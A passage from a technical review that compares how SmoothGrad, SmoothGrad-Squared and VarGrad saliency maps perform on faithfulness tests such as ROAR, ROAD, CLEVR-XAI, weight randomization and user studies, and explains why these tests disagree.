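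SmoothGrad scored worse than both the random ranking and a single raw gradient, at 15 times the computation of the raw gradient. On ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed, accuracy fell to 11.09% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% with VarGrad, compared with 63.53% for random removal. The pattern was similar for the other base methods, except that SmoothGrad on Guided Backpropagation beat the random ranking on all three datasets when 10% or 30% of pixels were removed.

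### The ranking kept the signs

An uninformative ranking should do about as well as a random one, but SmoothGrad's did worse. On Birdsnap, a network given only the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest was 27 percentage points more accurate than one given a random tenth.

The most likely explanation is that ROAR ranked the maps by their signed values. According to the study's appendix, squaring a map before ranking has the same effect as taking absolute values, so negative entries count by their size. Without squaring, the lowest-ranked pixels would be those with the most negative gradients. For the score 2x₁ − 5x₂, ROAR would then remove x₁ first and x₂, the more influential feature, last.

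The results of the reverse test fit this explanation. On Food-101, accuracy was 83.30% when only SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels were kept and 83.14% when only its bottom 10% were kept. Both ends of the ranking were almost equally informative, as expected if the sign carried little information about importance and the size carried a lot. SmoothGrad's top-10% score was also the best of any method, about ten points above SmoothGrad-Squared's 73.05%. Hooker and colleagues gave this test little weight because most methods scored within a narrow range.

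SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative entries, so the signed ranking cannot hurt their results. But they differ from SmoothGrad both in discarding the sign and in how they combine the samples, so comparing them with it does not isolate the effect of the sign. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate the two changes by squaring single maps without averaging. This moved the base methods from worse than random to slightly better than random. The largest reported gain was 8.43 percentage points, for Guided Backpropagation with 90% of pixels removed. The sign therefore explains only part of the poor result for a single gradient.

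ROAR did not test the absolute value of the averaged map, which is the version shown in most SmoothGrad pictures. The study shows that averaging squared gradients works better than squaring a single gradient, but it does not show that squaring before averaging works better than squaring afterward.

Srinivas and Fleuret found that absolute values helped in ROAR but hurt in a task of turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels. That task requires knowing which pixels count for the 8 and which count against the 3.

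### The retrained network is a different network

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but it tests a new network instead of the one whose decisions the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Srinivas and Fleuret object that a retrained network can rely on parts of the image that the original network did not use.

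Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of which contain a signal about the label. All 16 also share a common source of noise. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without signal first, which they considered the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the four features with signal. They concluded that only ROAR had evaluated the ranking correctly.

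However, the fitted model uses the other 12 features. A least-squares fit gives them nonzero weights because subtracting them cancels the shared noise, much as x₁ − x₂ recovers z when x₁ = z + noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. Removing them from the fitted model leaves the noise uncancelled, so the model's accuracy depends on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining features. Both tests gave correct results, because the test without retraining measured what the fitted model used and ROAR measured where the data held information about the label.

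Redundant pixels can also make a correct map score badly. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that pixel doesn't lower accuracy, because the retrained network uses the other. The 63.53% accuracy with nine tenths of the pixels removed suggests that photographs contain a great deal of redundancy.

### When the holes reveal the class

The removed pixels leave a visible pattern that the retrained network can learn from. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task where the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test removes it, but the retrained network still predicts the class from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain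 (GOAR)* (2024) lists several other studies that found problems with fixed fill values.

To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white pictures showing which pixels a map had selected. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% on the full images.

Gradient maps are prone to this leak because each one is computed for a particular class. In a linear classifier, every image with the same predicted class has the same gradient, and so the same mask. Averaging over noise may make the leak worse, since heavily smoothed maps of one class score vary less from image to image. The leak could help explain SmoothGrad's results in ROAR. If the masks revealed the original network's prediction, the retrained networks should be about as accurate as the original,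 and on Birdsnap and Food-101 their accuracy was within two points of the original's at every removal level.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces pixels less conspicuously. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where removed pixels touch, it solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognize the averaging.

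Changing the fill reversed SmoothGrad's position. With Integrated Gradients as the base method and retraining still in place, the order from best to worst was:

- **Fixed fill:** the plain base method, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad
- **Debiased fill:** SmoothGrad, the plain base method, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad

The debiased result contradicts the usual summary of ROAR, though only for one base method and one dataset of very small images. With Guided Backpropagation as the base, SmoothGrad-Squared was among the best methods in the final version of ROAD. Rong and colleagues did not test the raw gradient.

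The final version also skips retraining, so it tests the network that the maps explain. On CIFAR-10, this hardly changed the rankings (the correlation with and without retraining was 0.84) and cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The debiased fill also made the results more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first should favor similar methods to removing the least important first, and the correlation between those two rankings rose from 0.01 to 0.58 without retraining. On Food-101, however, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03, so whether a method looks good under ROAD can still depend on the order of removal.

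### Large holes do more damage

The shape of the mask can also bias the test. Scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbors, whereas one large hole can remove a bird's whole head. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used bird photographs from the CUB-200 dataset to compare removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area, both chosen without using the network.

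| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels (%) | Accuracy, random rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a map contains information about the network. This matters for the squared variants because Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, which made removing random pixels too weak a control.

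The random rectangle gives a rough idea of how much of the squared maps' success is due to shape. With 50% of pixels removed on Birdsnap, accuracy under SmoothGrad-Squared was 35% lower, in relative terms, than under random pixel removal. The corresponding drop for the rectangle on CUB-200 was 60%. SmoothGrad-Squared did better only at 10% removed, where its drop was 29% and the rectangle's was 13%. The comparison is loose because the datasets and training differ, but it suggests that the results for small removals are the best evidence that squared maps find something specific.

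Song and colleagues also tested the bias directly by blurring finished maps. A blur uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network, and it should not improve the score of a test that measures such information. In the 2026 version of their paper, they reran ROAR on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Across the three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, so ROAD's better fill does not remove this bias.

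They prove that a map can even lose all its information about the network and get a better ROAR score. Suppose the label equals the first of two random bits. Half of all networks use the first bit, the other half use the second, and each network's map correctly marks the bit it uses. Suppose we then replace every map with one that always marks the first bit. The new maps contain no information about the networks, but their average ROAR score is better because removing the first bit always removes the information needed to predict the label. The original maps score worse because half of them mark the second bit, which is useless for predicting the label.

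The gains from blurring were sometimes small, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared beat SmoothGrad by tens of points. But the unblurred maps followed the same pattern. Song and colleagues measured how much neighboring values in each mask differed, and this roughness alone accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. A method that finds objects will also have smoother masks, so the correlation doesn't show whether finding objects or smoothness produces the good scores.

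Averaging squared gradients probably makes masks smoother by itself, because squared maps have less relative sampling error. In the signed map, a pixel whose gradients average to nearly zero gets a random sign, which adds noise to the ranking.

Srinivas and Fleuret's own method, FullGrad, beat SmoothGrad-Squared in ROAR on CIFAR-100. FullGrad adds enlarged maps from the network's inner layers to the gradient map. This makes the result coarser, so the same bias may have helped FullGrad.

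### Deletion and insertion scores for squared gradients

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* compares signed and squared averages without retraining, using 10,000 ImageNet images and about 256 noisy copies of each. Its table also includes RISE, which gives coarse maps.

| Map | ResNet-50, deletion (lower is better) | ViT-B/16, deletion (lower is better) | ViT-B/16, insertion (higher is better) |
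|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.230 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.157 | 0.209 | 0.375 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ chosen per image | 0.187 | 0.170 | 0.412 |
| RISE | 0.174 | 0.298 | 0.412 |

Squaring improved insertion scores far more than deletion scores. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the deletion scores of SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared differ by 0.004, well within the reported margin of about 0.01. The paper's method of choosing σ helped the transformer but made deletion worse for ResNet-50, where it performed worse than even plain SmoothGrad.

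RISE ties for the best insertion score on the transformer, but its deletion score is much worse than those of the gradient methods. Coarse maps may score better on insertion because a restored patch of a photograph looks more natural than the same number of scattered pixels. This could explain some of SmoothGrad-Squared's advantage in insertion.

This comparison also puts the signed maps at a disadvantage. The study ranked their pixels by negative gradient, so it first removed the pixels whose brightening lowers the score. It justifies this ranking by a minus sign in its Fourier formula for the averaged gradient. But that sign cancels with another in the formula's definition of the odd part of a function, and the averaged gradient of f(x) = x is still +1. Neither this study nor ROAR includes a result for the absolute value of the averaged map.

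### What the scores establish for each variant

For plain SmoothGrad, ROAR shows that ranking pixels by signed value is a poor way to choose which ones to remove. Absolute values rank pixels differently, so this result is weak evidence against the usual absolute-value map. The ROAD result on CIFAR-10 is more favorable, but too narrow to show that SmoothGrad is generally faithful.

In their rerun, Song and colleagues tested the square of the averaged SmoothGrad map, which ranks pixels in the same order as its absolute value. Mask roughness accounts for most of the differences between methods in that experiment, so the map's position among them doesn't show how well it reflects the network.

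SmoothGrad-Squared has the broadest support. For three base methods and three datasets, its top-ranked pixels contained information that a new network could not easily recover from the remaining pixels. Its deletion scores on an unchanged network were at least as good as SmoothGrad's. These scores also suggest that ripples like those in the toy model do not dominate the squared maps of real networks. In the toy model, SmoothGrad-Squared ranks a feature first although removing it could change the score by at most 0.02. If such ripples dominated the maps of real networks, deleting the top pixels should have had little effect.

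VarGrad performed almost identically to SmoothGrad-Squared in ROAR, but it has less support elsewhere. The spectral study did not test it, and it came last among the Integrated Gradients variants when Rong and colleagues changed how removed pixels were filled in.

A fairer comparison would take little compute. A researcher could calculate the absolute value of the mean, the mean square and the variance from the same sampled gradients, then blur the three maps until they are equally rough. They could then remove pixels with ROAD's fill and score the network without retraining it, using random patches of similar shape as the control.

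## Testing against known answers, altered models and the raw gradient

Tests that remove pixels run the network on damaged images. Other tests leave the image intact and compare the saliency map with a reference, such as the object the network should rely on, the map from a deliberately altered network, or the raw gradient.

### Questions about one object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built a benchmark from computer-generated scenes. Each scene shows 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain gray surface, and a network answers a question about it, such as what the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The simple version has 39,761 questions, each about a single target object, across 10,000 scenes. A good map should highlight the target and not the background or the other solids. Each scene has several questions, so a method that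 always highlights the most conspicuous object would score badly.

The benchmark has two measures of accuracy:

- **Mass accuracy** is the sum of the map's entries inside the target's outline, divided by the sum of all its entries.
- **Rank accuracy** is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that fall inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels in the outline.

The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.026, and a random ranking would have about the same rank accuracy.

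Mass accuracy depends on how a map is scaled as well as on which pixels it ranks highest. Suppose an object covers 100 of 1,000 pixels, and the map's entries are 3 on the object and 1 elsewhere. Rank accuracy is perfect, but mass accuracy is 0.25. Squaring the entries raises it to 0.5, and squaring them again raises it to 0.9, although the map contains no new information.

Arras and colleagues chose the best-scoring version of each method separately for each measure, so their SmoothGrad scores describe two different methods. For mass accuracy, the version they list as SmoothGrad averages squared gradients, which makes it SmoothGrad-Squared, and it squares the values again when merging the color channels. For rank accuracy, it averages signed gradients and then takes the largest absolute value across the three color channels. This second version produces the usual SmoothGrad picture, and ROAR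 did not test it.

### The gain depends on tuning

The tuning used the benchmark's own answers. It covered 800 combinations of settings for SmoothGrad (five noise levels from 2% to 30%, four sample counts from 20 to 300, four variants of the gradient and ten ways of merging the colors) and 20 for the raw gradient.

The best settings for both SmoothGrad and VarGrad were σ = 0.05 and n = 300. The table gives average scores for questions the network answered correctly. "Large" means more than 1,000 pixels of the target were visible, and the last column counts a pixel as correct if it lies on any object in the scene.

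| Method | Mass, all targets | Mass, large | Rank, all targets | Rank, large | Rank, any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
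| Raw gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

Smoothing improved on the raw gradient by 0.11 in mass accuracy and 0.15 in rank accuracy. With at least 10% noise and at most 100 copies, a range that includes the usual settings, SmoothGrad and VarGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower in mass accuracy and 0.08 lower in rank accuracy. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would then be at most about 0.50, close to the raw gradient's 0.49. Half the targets were small, covering an average of 189 pixels, and stronger noise may have hidden them.

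The benchmark's complex questions, which involve several objects, provide a partial check on the tuning, partial because they use the same scenes as the simple questions. Arras and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen on the simple questions. For the objects that each question singles out, SmoothGrad still led by 0.04 in mass accuracy and 0.05 in rank accuracy, a smaller lead than on the simple questions.

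The raw gradient scored slightly higher than SmoothGrad in two columns of the table, mass accuracy for large targets and the share of top-ranked pixels on objects of any kind. In the second comparison, about two thirds of SmoothGrad's top pixels were on the empty background. Arras and colleagues warn that noisy copies may be unlike the training data and make a network behave unreliably. Noise adds texture to smooth gray surfaces, and the network may be responding to that texture.

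Averages are also a poor guide to any single map. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.33. Arras and colleagues show maps for three questions that the network answered correctly with very high confidence. On these, SmoothGrad scored 0.03, 0.14 and 0.75, the raw gradient scored 0.25, 0.10 and 0.85, and relevance propagation scored at least 0.94 each time.

The outline shows where the answer is, but the network may use other parts of the image. To find "the large ball", a network may have to compare it with the other balls, so a map that highlights those other balls could be accurate. The outline also leaves out shadows, which can reveal an object's shape. Questions about color avoid the shadow problem because only the object itself shows its color. On color questions, SmoothGrad scored higher than the raw gradient by 0.06 in mass accuracy and 0.12 in rank accuracy.

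### Why CLEVR-XAI and ROAR disagree

In ROAR, VarGrad far outperformed SmoothGrad, but in CLEVR-XAI it was generally no better. Arras and colleagues blame ROAR's retraining and altered images, which they consider too far removed from the original network and its task. Their criticism is fair, but the results differ for more specific reasons.

The most important difference is probably how the two tests treat sign. ROAR ranks by signed values, while CLEVR-XAI's rank accuracy uses absolute values, and on that measure SmoothGrad scored 0.49 and VarGrad 0.46. SmoothGrad-Squared was also a candidate for that measure, but the tuning did not select it. Taking the absolute value of the mean therefore worked at least as well as squaring before averaging, contrary to what ROAR's results suggest.

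ROAR also averaged fewer copies than CLEVR-XAI, 15 rather than 300. The larger count cuts the sampling error of a signed average by a factor of about 4.5. Squared maps have less relative sampling error to begin with, so a small sample count favors them.

ROAR also gives higher scores to maps that mark large connected areas for removal, regardless of what the network uses. CLEVR-XAI doesn't favor maps that cover a whole object and its surroundings, because pixels outside the object's outline lower the map's score.

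The two tests gave consistent results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which scored almost the same in ROAR and had mass accuracies of 0.60 and 0.58 in CLEVR-XAI. The results differ for plain SmoothGrad, but most of that difference may disappear once the signs are removed. CLEVR-XAI is better evidence about the usual absolute-value map, but it covers one small network and artificial scenes.

### Blurring beats SmoothGrad on image grids

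Combining several real photographs can provide a rough known answer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid. They computed a map for one class and measured the share of its positive entries that fell on that class's photograph. A uniform map scores 0.25.

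Rao and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with a Gaussian blur of the finished map on two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, using Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input as base methods. SmoothGrad averaged over 15 noisy copies, at the best noise level between 1% and 30%. The blur did clearly better in three of the four comparisons, but it did not help the gradient multiplied by the input on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which recenters the values inside a network and so can scramble the signs of the contributions.

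Part of the blur's advantage is statistical. The score counts only positive entries, so random fluctuations around zero add about equally to all four photographs and pull the score toward 0.25. The blur had a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, which shrinks the fluctuations by a factor of about 100 if neighboring entries fluctuate independently. Averaging 15 copies shrinks sampling error by a factor of about 4. More copies would narrow the difference but would require much more computation.

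The grid score can penalize a correct map, because the network sees all four photographs. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the photograph of one may contain evidence for the other, and a map that marks this evidence would be right. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version in which each photograph has its own classification head, and the other three photographs cannot affect that head's output.

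In this version, any attribution to the other photographs is certainly wrong. Raw gradients there are exactly zero for both clean and noisy copies, so SmoothGrad also gives zero. The blur is better at picking out the right photograph in an ordinary grid, but here it spreads attribution across the borders to pixels that cannot have any influence, and its score drops somewhat.

Passing the stricter version is a low bar, since it does not check whether the map is right within the correct photograph.

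### Scrambling the weights

A map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses its training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) made this into a test, and Adebayo and colleagues repeated it in 2020 with more methods on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier:

1. Compute a map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random ones and compute the map again.
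3. Continue downward, one layer at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Guided Backpropagation and several related methods kept producing similar maps after the higher layers had been randomized. SmoothGrad, VarGrad and the raw gradient were among the methods that did better.

SmoothGrad is unlikely to fail a test that replaces the final layer's weights. A logit is a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients, and new weights change that sum for every noisy copy. Methods such as Guided Backpropagation can fail because they alter the backward pass and discard some of the gradient information.

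Passing the altered-model test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. A program that turned the sum of all the weights into a barcode would pass, because the barcode would change whenever the model was altered, yet it would not explain the model's behavior. *The Generalizability of Explanations* also argues that most outputs related to a model would pass.

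A failure is more informative than a pass, although it may not carry over to other networks. Guided Backpropagation did fairly well in CLEVR-XAI. The question there enters the network only after the convolutional layers, so a map that ignored the later layers could not tell which object the question was about. Guided Backpropagation put 0.58 of its mass on the target and only 0.72 on all objects together, so its maps must have depended on the later layers of that 12-layer network.

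### Planting a fault

Adebayo and colleagues also gave networks specific faults and checked whether the maps revealed them. In one experiment, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background.

They compared each map with a mask that was bright over the whole background and dark over the animal. Both maps revealed the fault. Structural similarity to the mask was 0.63 for SmoothGrad and 0.62 for the raw gradient, a difference smaller than the standard error.

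This measure depends heavily on contrast, as the other variants' scores show. The square of the finished SmoothGrad map, which the study calls SmoothGrad-Squared, had a similarity of 0.063, and VarGrad's was 0.075. When the researchers weighted the mask by the map for the background alone, these scores rose to 0.89 and 0.98, above SmoothGrad's 0.83. Squared maps are mostly dark, so they match a mostly dark reference well and an evenly bright one badly, and neither set of scores is good evidence about which variant is more faithful.

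For a second fault, Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. For each affected image, they compared the map from the faulty network with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps would not help anyone find mislabeled images. The maps could still be accurate, because a network can use the same pixels to reach the opposite answer, and a map of absolute values looks the same in both cases.

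In a third test, they used photographs of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset to compare the maps from a network trained on clothing with those from networks trained on something else. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps in each comparison.

| What the other network was trained on | SmoothGrad | Square of the SmoothGrad map |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.37 |
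| Birds and dogs | 0.008 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | −0.010 | −0.010 |

A rank correlation ignores scale, so squaring the entries affects it only by removing their signs. The signed maps were unrelated, but in two of the three cases the sizes of the entries were high and low in partly the same places. The networks had been trained on quite different tasks, so some of the structure people see in a SmoothGrad picture must come from the image or from properties the networks share. Such agreement is likely for images of clothing on a black background, since most networks would respond to the only object there.

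### Do the maps help people find faults?

The rating study of adversarially trained networks found that people prefer smoother maps, but preferring a map is different from being able to use it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of map, then rated the classifier's readiness for sale from 1 to 5.

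For the classifier without a fault, the average rating was 3.88 with raw gradients, 3.77 with SmoothGrad and 2.81 with Integrated Gradients. For a classifier that had learned to recognize breeds by their backgrounds, the ratings were 2.35, 1.98 and 3.05, respectively. People who saw SmoothGrad maps lowered their rating by 1.79 points when the classifier was faulty, compared with 1.53 points for those who saw raw gradients. The ratings with SmoothGrad and raw gradients did not differ significantly for either classifier.

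The background fault is the most useful case because the maps can reveal it. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. Other faults, such as random training labels or a scrambled top layer, made the classifiers predict obviously wrong breeds. Participants rejected those classifiers mainly because of the predictions and rarely mentioned the maps.

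The study compares different kinds of map but reports no ratings from people who saw predictions without a map, so it can't show how much any map helps. The participants could also recognize a wrong breed without a map, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on maps in a field they don't know.

Research on other methods gives little reason to expect a large benefit. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Alqaraawi and others in which relevance propagation maps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. They also cite two studies that cast doubt on whether attribution maps help people correct a model's errors. Smoothing could still help, but the one direct comparison covered here found no significant advantage over the raw gradient.

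### Distance from the raw gradient

Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid both known answers and human judgment by measuring how far a map departs from the raw gradient. For many methods, nobody can write down the smoother model that the explanation gap compares with the network, so in practice they estimate the gap from how fine-grained the maps are:

1. Replace each entry of the map with its rank, so that only the order of the pixels matters.
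2. Break the picture down into waves of different spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform, and compute the power at each frequency.
3. Average over all directions and scale the powers to add up to 1.
4. Multiply each frequency by its power and add the results.

A map's expected frequency is the average of its frequencies, weighted by each one's share of the power. A map with half its power at frequency 10 and half at frequency 30 has an expected frequency of 20. These frequencies describe variation across the width and height of the picture, whereas the ripple's frequency in the toy models describes how the score changes with a pixel's value. The estimated gap is the absolute difference between the expected frequency of a method's map and that of the raw gradient.

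The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10⁴.

| Network and data | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, ten ImageNet classes | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% on the small network that Mehrpanah and colleagues built to isolate the effect of ReLU, by 6% on ResNet-50 and by less than 1% on the transformer, ViT-B/16. Results from the small network therefore overstate how much SmoothGrad changes the maps of larger image classifiers.

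The transformer's low value seems to come from its architecture. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained it with ReLU instead of its usual smooth activation, the raw gradient's expected frequency was slightly lower (0.239 against 0.248), although their theory predicts that ReLU should raise it. They suggest that the theory's assumptions may not suit transformers.

Two maps can be very different and still have a small gap. Integrated Gradients, for example, computes something quite different from the raw gradient but has a gap of only 0.007 on the small network. Flipping a map from left to right leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so the estimated gap would be zero even if every bright pixel were on the wrong side. Mehrpanah and colleagues count insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage, but it is a serious defect when explaining a single photograph.

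Sampling error can also make SmoothGrad look more faithful. Random error that differs from pixel to pixel adds fine detail, which raises the map's expected frequency. If the fully averaged map is smoother than the raw gradient, averaging fewer copies can bring the SmoothGrad map's expected frequency closer to the raw gradient's while making the map less accurate.

The more basic objection is still that the raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. In CLEVR-XAI, the raw gradient had less of its mass on the target than the tuned smoothed maps did, but it would still be the most faithful by this measure.

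Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge the zero and say that the gap is mainly useful for comparing methods, because it indicates how much engineering went into making an explanation simpler. This is a reasonable answer for someone interested in tiny changes to the image. But if the interest is in visible changes, a departure from the raw gradient may be an improvement, and the gap can't be used to distinguish improvements from distortions.

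### What each test counts as faithful

The results below are for the versions of SmoothGrad that each study used.

| Test | What counts as faithful | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | A new network does badly without the top-ranked pixels | SmoothGrad ranked by sign did worse than random, and the squared and variance versions did far better |
| CLEVR-XAI | The map highlights the object in question | Better than the raw gradient after tuning, with little or no gain in mass accuracy near the usual settings |
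| Image grid | Positive entries fall on the right photograph | Worse than blurring the finished map in three of four comparisons |
| Disconnected grid | Photographs that cannot affect the score get nothing | SmoothGrad passes by construction, and blurring leaks across borders |
| Random weights | The map changes when the network loses its training | SmoothGrad and VarGrad pass |
| Planted background | The map shows that the network uses the background | SmoothGrad and the raw gradient do equally well |
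| Quality testers | People reject a faulty classifier | No significant difference between SmoothGrad and the raw gradient |
| Explanation gap | The map is as fine-grained as the raw gradient | A loss of 0.104 on a small ReLU network, 0.017 on ResNet-50 and 0.001 on ViT-B/16 |
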